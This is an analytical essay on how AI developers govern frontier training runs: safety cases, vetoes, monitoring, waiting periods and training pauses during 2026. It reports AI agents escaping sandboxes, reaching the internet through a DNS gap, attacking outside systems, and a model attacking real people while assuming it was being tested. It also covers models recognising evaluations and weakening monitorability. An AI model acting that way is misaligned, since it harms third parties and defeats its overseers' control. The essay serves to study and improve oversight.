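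The document then goes to several senior leaders, among them the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentary on the 2023 rules, argued that several groups should have to sign off on any decision to continue risky development. It cited the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after engineers had advised against the launch but could not veto it.

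A veto could also affect whom the company appoints as head of safety. If that person can stop a run worth billions, the company has a reason to choose someone who rarely objects. A more sceptical person who could only advise might find more problems. OpenAI's plan reduces this danger somewhat by giving several people a veto, but two of the three posts are in research, where people have the most to gain from a new model.

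The senior leader in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in performance reviews. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that the aim is to give training teams a reason to push safety work forward themselves. Whether this worked would depend largely on how the company counted incidents. A leader whose team found and reported a problem early should not receive a worse review than one whose team never noticed it.

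### When a run stops and what the public learns

OpenAI's guidelines contain two conditions for suspending a run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert by the deadline, the affected runs pause automatically. If staff discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, they pause every affected run using a plan prepared in advance.

The automatic pause would probably not have stopped the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, because it applies to unanswered alerts. Responders answered the June alarm but wrongly let the evaluation continue. The other condition would have been more useful because it would have required staff to pause all work that relied on the shared server once they found that agents controlled it, instead of restarting the tests within days. However, OpenAI requires a safety case for RL runs, and the attack took place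 during an evaluation. The company would need a similar argument for dangerous tests, unless it treats them as part of the run.

After a serious case of misalignment, researchers would look for the cause in the model's training. They could retrain the model without one element to see whether the behaviour disappears, or run it repeatedly from the same point to see how often it misbehaves. Staff elsewhere in the company would receive regular updates and could request the original records and samples from the misaligned model. 杨 adds that the company should be able to trace every later use of that model. Its output may have become training data or code for other models, so deleting the model would not remove its influence.

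OpenAI also says that affected third parties should be told as soon as possible, and that the public should receive the findings, a review of what went wrong and a list of operational changes once the investigation ends. The investigation has no deadline, so the public could wait a long time. Early notice to third parties matters more for limiting damage, and Hugging Face would have benefited from it in July.

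### Practice and aspiration

OpenAI wrote that structured documentation "should be required" before a run continues, and called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The company was reportedly already putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them within weeks. The guidelines therefore describe how OpenAI intends to work but do not yet bind it as a formal framework would.

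Some related safeguards are more developed. In August, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In November it described *Control Room*, a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also halts it if the system itself fails. The company trains models without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

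| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training | OpenAI says it has required this since August |
| Means of stopping a model's output quickly | OpenAI says it has built the system |
| Training without internet access | OpenAI described this as its practice in November |
| Safety document, dissent report, vetoes and performance reviews | OpenAI recommended these in September and said it was introducing them |
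| Public disclosure after serious incidents | Part of the same recommendations |
| A framework that makes the guidelines formal rules | OpenAI said in September that it was writing one |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors | Aspiration |

The legal position is weaker still, because a run without a safety case would probably not breach OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which mainly covers released models. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, an earlier online post, noted that Anthropic had not clearly committed to producing such cases, although it had said it intended to keep risks acceptably low. OpenAI's guidelines are more specific, but they still do not make clear how strong an argument has to be before a run may continue.

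### Evidence about a model that does not exist yet

A safety case for release covers a finished model, which testers can examine with the safeguards its customers will use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning it. This is harder to support because the claim has to cover every version of the model that the run might produce before the next review, and none of them exists at the start. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller runs, earlier checkpoints and tests of the model's surroundings.

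OpenAI used smaller runs in this way in August, when it held back its largest planned RL run. Staff first trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to study their behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This works best when the smaller run uses the same tasks, graders and tools as the large one. If a small model finds a way to cheat a grader, the flaw is in the grader, and a larger model will probably find it too. But a small model that never cheats may lack the skill to do so, and a larger model could still cheat.

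A small run can also miss rare events that would occur in a larger one. Suppose agents make 100,000 attempts at tasks in a small run and none escapes from its sandbox. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The escape rate could therefore be 3 in 100,000. If the large run involves ten million attempts, staff should be prepared for up to 300 escapes, even if the larger model is no more inclined to escape than the smaller one. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not if the agents communicate, as OpenAI's did.

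Earlier checkpoints resemble the future model more closely because they come from the same run. They are most useful for predicting a short way ahead in training and for behaviour that is changing slowly. OpenAI found that the probing of forbidden systems became more common as training went on, so a reassuring test result in the first week would have been weak evidence about behaviour in the last. One checkpoint can also pass a test because it behaves well, and a later one because it recognises the test. Staff could not tell the two apart from the scores alone, which is presumably why OpenAI wants its teams to track whether models recognise tests.

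Tests of a model's surroundings depend less on the model itself. A cluster with no internet connection keeps a strong model off the internet as well as a weak one, as long as nobody adds a connection. Control Room can stop a model's output whatever the model is able to do, although someone or something must first decide to stop it. But a sandbox is software, and tests show only that particular attackers failed to break it. The attackers may be human experts or an older model trained to misbehave, and neither kind of test shows what a more skilled model would find. The evidence also stops applying when the surroundings change, such as when staff add a shared server or leave access keys on one.

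Safeguards that rely on the model's own behaviour are the hardest to test in advance. Software that reads a model's written reasoning may work well on today's models and fail on the next. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after the company dismissed them, mentions that monitors became less able to follow the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models, and that this ability is declining in frontier models generally. A safety case that cited a monitor's results on earlier models would have overstated its value for Astra. Training against misbehaviour has a similar weakness. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned behaviour in AI, that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. This is good evidence about the models tested, but to apply it to a new model, staff would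 need a reason to think the training has the same effect on a model that is better at spotting tests.

A good safety case would state the limited range of this evidence. The grid company might argue that its run is safe until the model enters five networks, agents receive a new tool or the security team finds a way out of the sandbox, whichever comes first. It would then need new evidence to continue. Staff could base a fairly modest argument for each stretch of training on the latest checkpoint, instead of trying to prove at the start that the finished model will be safe.

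### Criticisms from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety and law researchers at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. In much of the AI literature, researchers instead try to justify a finished model by showing that testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests such as firing birds into the engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe.

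On this view, OpenAI's guidelines improve on a safety case written just before release, but they start late because they apply to RL, when the company has already chosen the model's data and design. Feakins and colleagues want managers to think about harm before making those choices. One of their examples is a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A company writing a safety case for an RL run can note that its monitors no longer work well on such a model, but it has already paid for the pre-training.

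They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", which other researchers have proposed, because the stages affect one another and separate documents could miss the connections. But someone has to decide on a particular date whether a run goes ahead, and that person needs an argument about that run. A company could meet both needs with one safety case that it extends at each stage, so that the people reviewing an RL run can see which dangers the pre-training team left for them to address.

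Another criticism is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that AI developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk, and that his criticism applies to cases done badly. That is true, but the criticism still matters if companies under pressure tend to do them badly.

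A clear structure can expose some weak reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed safety case for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. For the grid company, the case would need more than a score of zero on the mock networks. It would also have to give reasons to believe that real networks are no easier to enter and that the model was trying its hardest. A reviewer can challenge each of these steps separately once they are written down.

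OpenAI's dissent report is a more direct remedy for confirmation bias. It resembles a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. Some AI researchers have recommended reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The writer of a dissent report only has to find the flaws in somebody else's argument, so dissent reports may work well even if complete risk cases do not.

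A dissent report's value depends on whether its writer can be frank. The people who prepare the safety case want the run to go ahead, and the dissenter has to work with them afterwards. Days after OpenAI published its guidelines, it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They deny any misconduct, and their letter gives only their side of the dispute. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports that another safety employee resigned and blamed a culture of rapid development for increasing the risk of failures. A company that wants honest dissent reports has to convince staff that writing them is safe, though these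 accounts don't show that anyone has suppressed such a report.

Campos and colleagues would do more to separate the people who write a safety case from those who judge it. One person would own each risk, the board would oversee senior managers' decisions, and an audit team protected from colleagues' pressure could challenge both. OpenAI's guidelines go partway by letting its Safety and Security Committee see safety cases and giving auditors enough access to check them, but they give neither group a veto.

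The lack of data on failures is harder to fix. By the same rule of thumb, an engineer who wanted to show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours would need three billion hours without one. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Four barriers that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together once in a hundred million times if the failures were unrelated. An agent trying to escape makes the failures related, because it can keep trying the next barrier and share what it learns with other agents. AI developers therefore cannot multiply the failure rates of their safeguards, even if they know those rates.

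Companies can still learn from near misses. Anthropic's six intrusions in 141,006 test runs gave it a rough rate for one kind of failure, and other companies could use such figures if they knew how similar their own tests were to Anthropic's. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods will not transfer to AI, and note that safety engineers also use qualitative arguments. A company can be fairly confident that a run without internet access is safer than one with it, without knowing the exact probability of an escape in either case. Such a comparison is enough to choose between safeguards, but it will not show that a run meets a numerical tolerance.

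Safety cases also take time and money. 卜 expects OpenAI's guidelines to lengthen training and raise the cost of compliance. The burden would be heaviest for a small company, which might have nobody free to write a dissent report. To limit delays, Campos and colleagues would have the company finish most of the analysis before the final run, when it is not yet paying for thousands of chips to stand idle. A company can also reuse much of one case in the next, such as the description of a sandbox. But staff may copy that description after someone has changed the sandbox, and one mistake could then undermine the case for several runs. The company would need a record of which runs rely on each part of the argument, so it can pause all of them if that part turns out to be wrong.

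## Checks during training and before internal use

Once a training run has started, staff can examine the model itself instead of relying on forecasts and smaller models. They can test saved checkpoints, review the model's behavior in training tasks, and set up alerts that pause the run. This evidence is about the current model, but staff need it to decide whether to keep training and whether to let colleagues use a later version.

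### Testing checkpoints

If a checkpoint breaks into a mock grid network, the company knows it has a model with that skill and should expect the finished model to have it too. A failure is harder to interpret because the checkpoint may lack the skill, it may not yet have learned to follow instructions and use tools, or the testers may have given it too little time.

According to METR, companies commonly say in their frameworks that they intend to avoid underestimating a model's abilities when they test it. Testers can do this by allowing more attempts, supplying better tools, or briefly training the checkpoint on similar tasks. These steps take time, so a company that tests many checkpoints may skip them for most. Its researchers may also use a model in more powerful ways than its testers do. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous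 problem in mathematics. A test of one agent working alone would be a poor guide to what such a team can do.

The number of test tasks also affects how precisely a company can estimate a model's success rate. In the grid example, a checkpoint that enters seven of the twenty mock networks has a success rate of 35%. If the networks are a fair sample of those it might attack, the 95% range for its true rate is about 18% to 57%. The company set its warning level at 25% and its threshold at 50%, so the model could be below both or above both. With 35 successes on a hundred networks, the range would narrow to about 26% to 45%, between the two levels.

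The Frontier Model Forum suggests that better automated tests and training metrics could identify the models that need slower, more expensive assessment. OpenAI followed a similar order with Astra. An early result that did not rule out a Critical rating justified extra precautions 25 days before OpenAI had the evidence to confirm the rating.

A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog describes an approach for when a model fails a check, in which staff quickly identify the likely cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and try again. However, repeated attempts may eventually produce a misaligned model that the tests miss. Suppose three in ten attempts produce a misaligned model, and the tests catch four in five of those and never flag a good one. If staff retry until a model passes, the chance that they keep a misaligned one is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. If nine in ten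 attempts go wrong, the chance is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.10), or about 64%. Many failures suggest that a large share of attempts go wrong, so a pass after many failures is much weaker evidence of alignment than a pass at the first attempt. The post allows for this by calling for a change of plan if attempts keep failing in the same way.

### Reviewing what the model does in training

An RL run leaves a record of everything the model tried. This record can reveal what the training is rewarding, including behavior in situations nobody thought to test. OpenAI found only afterwards that some of its training had rewarded agents for probing forbidden systems. A reviewer who notices such a pattern early can fix the task before the behavior spreads.

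People can read only a small part of the record. Suppose a run contains ten million attempts, and the model does something seriously wrong in one out of every 10,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 attempts at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one case. Software can scan all ten million, but it makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless attempts, staff will receive about 900 real alerts and 10,000 false ones.

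The record also covers only the situations that the training tasks contain. A model may have leaked no private messages during training simply because the tasks never gave it any. Reviewers often rely on the model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention to cheat before the model acts on it. OpenAI says it assesses how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

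### Alerts and stopping times

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constantin. In its November account, the company said it monitored frontier models in nearly all internal and external uses, and in every internal use that involved tools.

Monitoring takes an extra 20% of computing power, so a job that would occupy 10,000 chips needs about 12,000. A company that has only 10,000 gets about 17% less work done in the same time. That is a substantial loss for a company short of chips, though small compared with the loss from halting a large run for weeks.

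OpenAI says its Control Room system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Once someone decides to intervene, the system must halt the model's output within 35 seconds.

Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds. They would take 180,000 actions in 30 minutes and 3,500 in 35 seconds. Even if the system works as intended, most of the activity happens before anyone receives an alert.

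The time people take to decide can matter more than either figure. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In that time, the 1,000 agents in the example would have taken 900,000 actions. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

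OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet responds to a fairly easily recognised event without waiting for a person. Stopping automatically for every kind of alert would be much harder. With the error rates in the earlier example, the company would stop work about eleven times by mistake for each real case.

Stopping quickly limits the damage but does not show why the model misbehaved. Staff may fix the flaw in the training environment and leave the model just as inclined to exploit the next one. To learn whether the tendency is gone, they have to test the model again.

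### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Doing so does not necessarily change how a model behaves, and Anthropic has tried to measure when it does. During automated audits, investigators examined the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had influenced its choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The judge found that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

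The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. AISI saw the second kind of behaviour in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise during a cyber evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

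Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, so staff can learn much less from a clean result. If they run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for rare events. If awareness influenced the model in 43% of the tests and staff set those aside, 570 remain and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If they count only the tests in which the model never considered that it might be in a test, and those make up 4% of the total, 40 remain and the limit is 7.5%.

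That last figure is too pessimistic if a model usually behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. But staff need evidence of this, which the usual tests cannot provide. More realistic tests may help. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI replays records of its staff's work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in those situations. These replays probably resemble real work more closely than invented scenarios do, although a capable model may still notice that it is in a replay.

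### Internal deployment as a separate decision

OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets separate conditions for research, internal deployment and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can check the decision at each stage, but the document does not require it to check every one.

| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Checks before the next stage |
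|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
| Internal deployment | In staff's daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters against misuse, and monitoring | More safety tests, and a system card (a public report of the results). For the most capable models, also outside testing and a review of alerts from internal use |
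| Release | With many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, filters, and investigation of suspected misuse afterwards | None, as this is the last stage |

OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a large change in risk, because the model can now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. The company also says that research has not yet made alignment enough to prevent harm on its own. Isolation makes up for that at the research stage, but once the model is in internal use, the company depends much more on alignment, which it has to judge from tests that the model may recognise. Monitoring continues, but it mostly detects harm that has already begun. The decision to allow internal use may therefore need stronger evidence than the decision to continue a well-isolated run.

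The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

Delaying only the public release of a model may make some risks worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise its researchers keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to build the next one, while outsiders know less about what the company can do. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton used METR's figures to estimate that the models available to most Anthropic staff between February and September 2026 averaged about five points above its public ones on the company's capability index. At the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, that lead is more than four months.

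Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models in their internal research. That would close the gap and give outsiders a chance to find problems first. But it would also give a company eager to use a model in research a reason to release it too early, so the rule would depend on a strict check before release.

### One model under three waiting rules

Other proposals set a minimum time between training a model and using it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced such a wait at Anthropic, the company he heads, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He also proposed a law with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen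 its wait over time.

Earlier that month, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) had proposed a broader rule. Whenever staff saved a checkpoint, they would send an auditor its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, they could continue training the checkpoint but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The rule would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a particular incident.

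In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, tentatively suggested a much longer lag. Under the proposal, as Anna Wang quotes it, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research.

Suppose a company saves a checkpoint on 1 March 2027 that is already substantially more capable than its current model, then continues the training run until 31 March. The table shows when each rule would let staff go ahead if nothing else held them back.

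| Rule | What staff must wait to do | Checkpoint of 1 March | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 days | Use it to make later models more capable | Depends on whether it counts as a trained model | 14 April |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60 to 90 days | The same | The same | 30 May to 29 June |
| Anna Wang, 10 days | Use it internally for anything except safety testing | 11 March | 10 April |
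| Anna Wang, 90 days | The same | 30 May | 29 June |
| AI Futures Project, nine months | Use it in AI research | 1 December | 31 December |

Under Anthropic's rule, an engineer could use the finished model on 31 March to work on a customer product, while a colleague designing the next training run would have to use an older model until 14 April. The company would have to distinguish the two kinds of work, which is difficult when the same code can serve both. Anna Wang's rule avoids this problem by blocking nearly all internal use. Its 10-day wait is shorter than Anthropic's but covers more uses. The auditor also has a dated record, and staff could not later substitute a different checkpoint because its hash would not match.

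With the nine-month lag, researchers on 31 March 2027 could not use any model trained after June 2026. If the company released the new model in June 2027, its customers could use it six months before its own AI researchers could. The rule would also have to cover customers who do AI research, or a rival could gain more from the model than the company that built it. As quoted, the rule makes no exception for safety research, which Anthropic's waiting period does not restrict.

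### How much a wait can achieve

A wait could slow progress, since researchers have to work with an older, weaker model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they grow by about 9% during a 14-day wait and 46% during a 60-day wait. Over nine months they grow almost sixfold, so researchers would be using models that can complete tasks of about five hours when the best models can complete tasks of 27 hours. In practice, models improve in jumps, and a long lag would slow the trend itself.

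Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the shorter waits into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a rougher calculation. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the company gains 84 days. Häggström considers even that hopelessly inadequate. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions, but neither gives much reason to expect a 14-day wait to slow development by more than a few months.

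The stronger argument for a short wait is that it allows time for tests, but 14 days is not much time for them. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Fourteen calendar days contain only ten business days. The same survey reports that METR spent three weeks actively evaluating GPT-5. A company can make up some of the difference by testing earlier checkpoints, so that staff only have to confirm the results on the finished model.

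More computers can help staff find rare problems, because a thousand copies of a model running for two weeks produce nearly forty years of experience. They help less with problems that take a long time to develop. Anna Wang mentions large groups of agents, long tasks and memory as sources of such problems, and for that reason would lengthen the wait as models improve. At OpenAI, nine weeks passed between an agent's first attempt to get around the internet block on 8 May and the attack on Hugging Face. A two-week wait starting on 8 May would have ended before OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' messages.

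A waiting rule can also discourage the testing it is meant to allow. If a company had to stop training for ten days at every checkpoint it submitted, submitting six would pause training for 60 days and submitting two would pause it for 20. The company would have good reason to submit only two, and staff would then know less about what happened between them. Anna Wang lets training continue during the wait partly for this reason. Her rule may encourage a company to register more checkpoints, since each one starts its own waiting period. If staff registered one every week with a 10-day wait, the newest version they could use would always be between 10 and 17 days old. The auditor would then need to check that someone had tested each version properly during the wait.

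Late repairs create a similar problem. If staff find a fault on the ninth day of a 10-day wait and fix it with a little more training, the weights change, so the hash changes and the wait starts again. A company in a hurry might prefer to leave a minor fault alone. One option Anna Wang lists is to count the time from any earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the deployed model. Small repairs would then not restart the wait, but someone would have to judge whether the repaired model was still similar enough for the earlier tests to apply.

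## Delaying training, alone or together

A waiting period holds back a model that already exists. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training itself, each acting alone. These were the main delays:

| Delay | What stopped | What continued | What would end it | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks from late July | RL on its latest models intended for release | Other research, as staff cleared each type of work | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Chosen |
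| OpenAI, Astra work, from 7 August | Training, tests and internal uses that fell short of new security rules | Astra work that met the rules | Moving each job to a secure environment | At least partly required |
| OpenAI, largest RL run, until 28 August | The run itself | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | Chosen |
| OpenAI, late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A confirmed repair and more attempts to break out | Chosen |
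| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Current products and other research | Leaders' satisfaction with progress on security and alignment | Chosen |

### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI had two separate reasons to slow down that summer, one of which was the attack on Hugging Face. After tracing the attack to its own agents, the company stopped RL training on its latest models, including some training of Astra, while staff strengthened its research environments and tried to break out of them. Management chose to pause because of this accident, before any test had linked Astra to the Critical threshold.

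The other reason was Astra itself. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day and paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules.

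Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework and said OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Read strictly, the framework requires safeguards during development only once a model *reaches* Critical, and OpenAI had not yet established that Astra had. It was still sensible to apply the rule to a model that might have reached Critical, because if staff had waited for proof, they would have worked on Astra under weaker security until September.

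The largest RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gave its new safety and security requirements as the reason for restarting, but did not report the results of the smaller runs it had done first. It was still holding back some small experimental runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. Staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two other, unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These examples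 cover fewer systems than the "many" in the definition, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious classification when in doubt.

The company then had to show that it could release such a model safely. In tests that tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks alongside decoy targets, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, although Astra might also have left the decoys alone because it recognised them. Refusals alone would have let through about one forbidden request in twelve. OpenAI added other filters and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to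 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might also stop legitimate work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

Seventeen days later, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. Its web traffic was supposed to go to an offline copy of the web, but the agent could also use a DNS resolver, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its improved security on 18 August. OpenAI had relied on new controls when it restarted its largest run, and an agent got around some of them within about three weeks.

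OpenAI's explanation is useful because it identifies the assumption that failed. The company had argued that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it, but staff took hours to stop the work. No formal rule required the pause. In its guidelines for safety cases, OpenAI recommended pausing everything that depends on a failed assumption, but it published those guidelines on 28 September, after it had announced the pause.

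OpenAI described its new defences on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built an offline training environment with several layers of isolation, then used its strongest models to attack them. Those models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that both RL training and internal use had resumed. These attacks are better evidence than OpenAI had given in August, because the attacking models had abilities similar to those of the models it wanted to contain. But if the pause ended on 1 October, as 日本時事新聞 reported, training had been running for three weeks before outsiders could read about the defences.

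OpenAI did not say in its August announcements who decided to stop or restart training, though its framework leaves such decisions to the company's leadership. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must be ultimately accountable for these decisions. State attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about its safety and security decisions, and the group thinks these commitments cover how quickly the company resumed training after only a partial repair.

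### Anthropic's postponement

Following two incidents reported in July, Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, which it disclosed at the start of September. One incident was the UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system to block agents that try to escape. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

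The November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next frontier model that month. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would wait until January, at least six weeks later than planned, to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pre-training and inference (running trained models) to safety work. It also postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026).

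A developer gives up relatively little by stopping before pre-training, because no half-finished run is tying up chips. Reassigning the staff may matter more than postponing the run, since they would otherwise have spent the six weeks making later models more capable.

Amodei presents the delay as voluntary, and since February Anthropic's policy has contained no unconditional promise to pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's leaders ought to be satisfied, and a team that wanted to start in January could argue that almost any progress was enough.

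### The cost of pausing alone

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them fall behind competitors. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, so a rival that didn't slow down could offer customers a model that can handle tasks that are nearly a third longer.

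A simple game shows why this makes caution difficult. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to delay their next training run. A delay by either company is worth 2 points to each of them, because it lowers the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry. A company that delays loses 1 point for the lost time. If only one company delays, it also loses customers worth 3 points to the other.

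| | B delays | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A carries on** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

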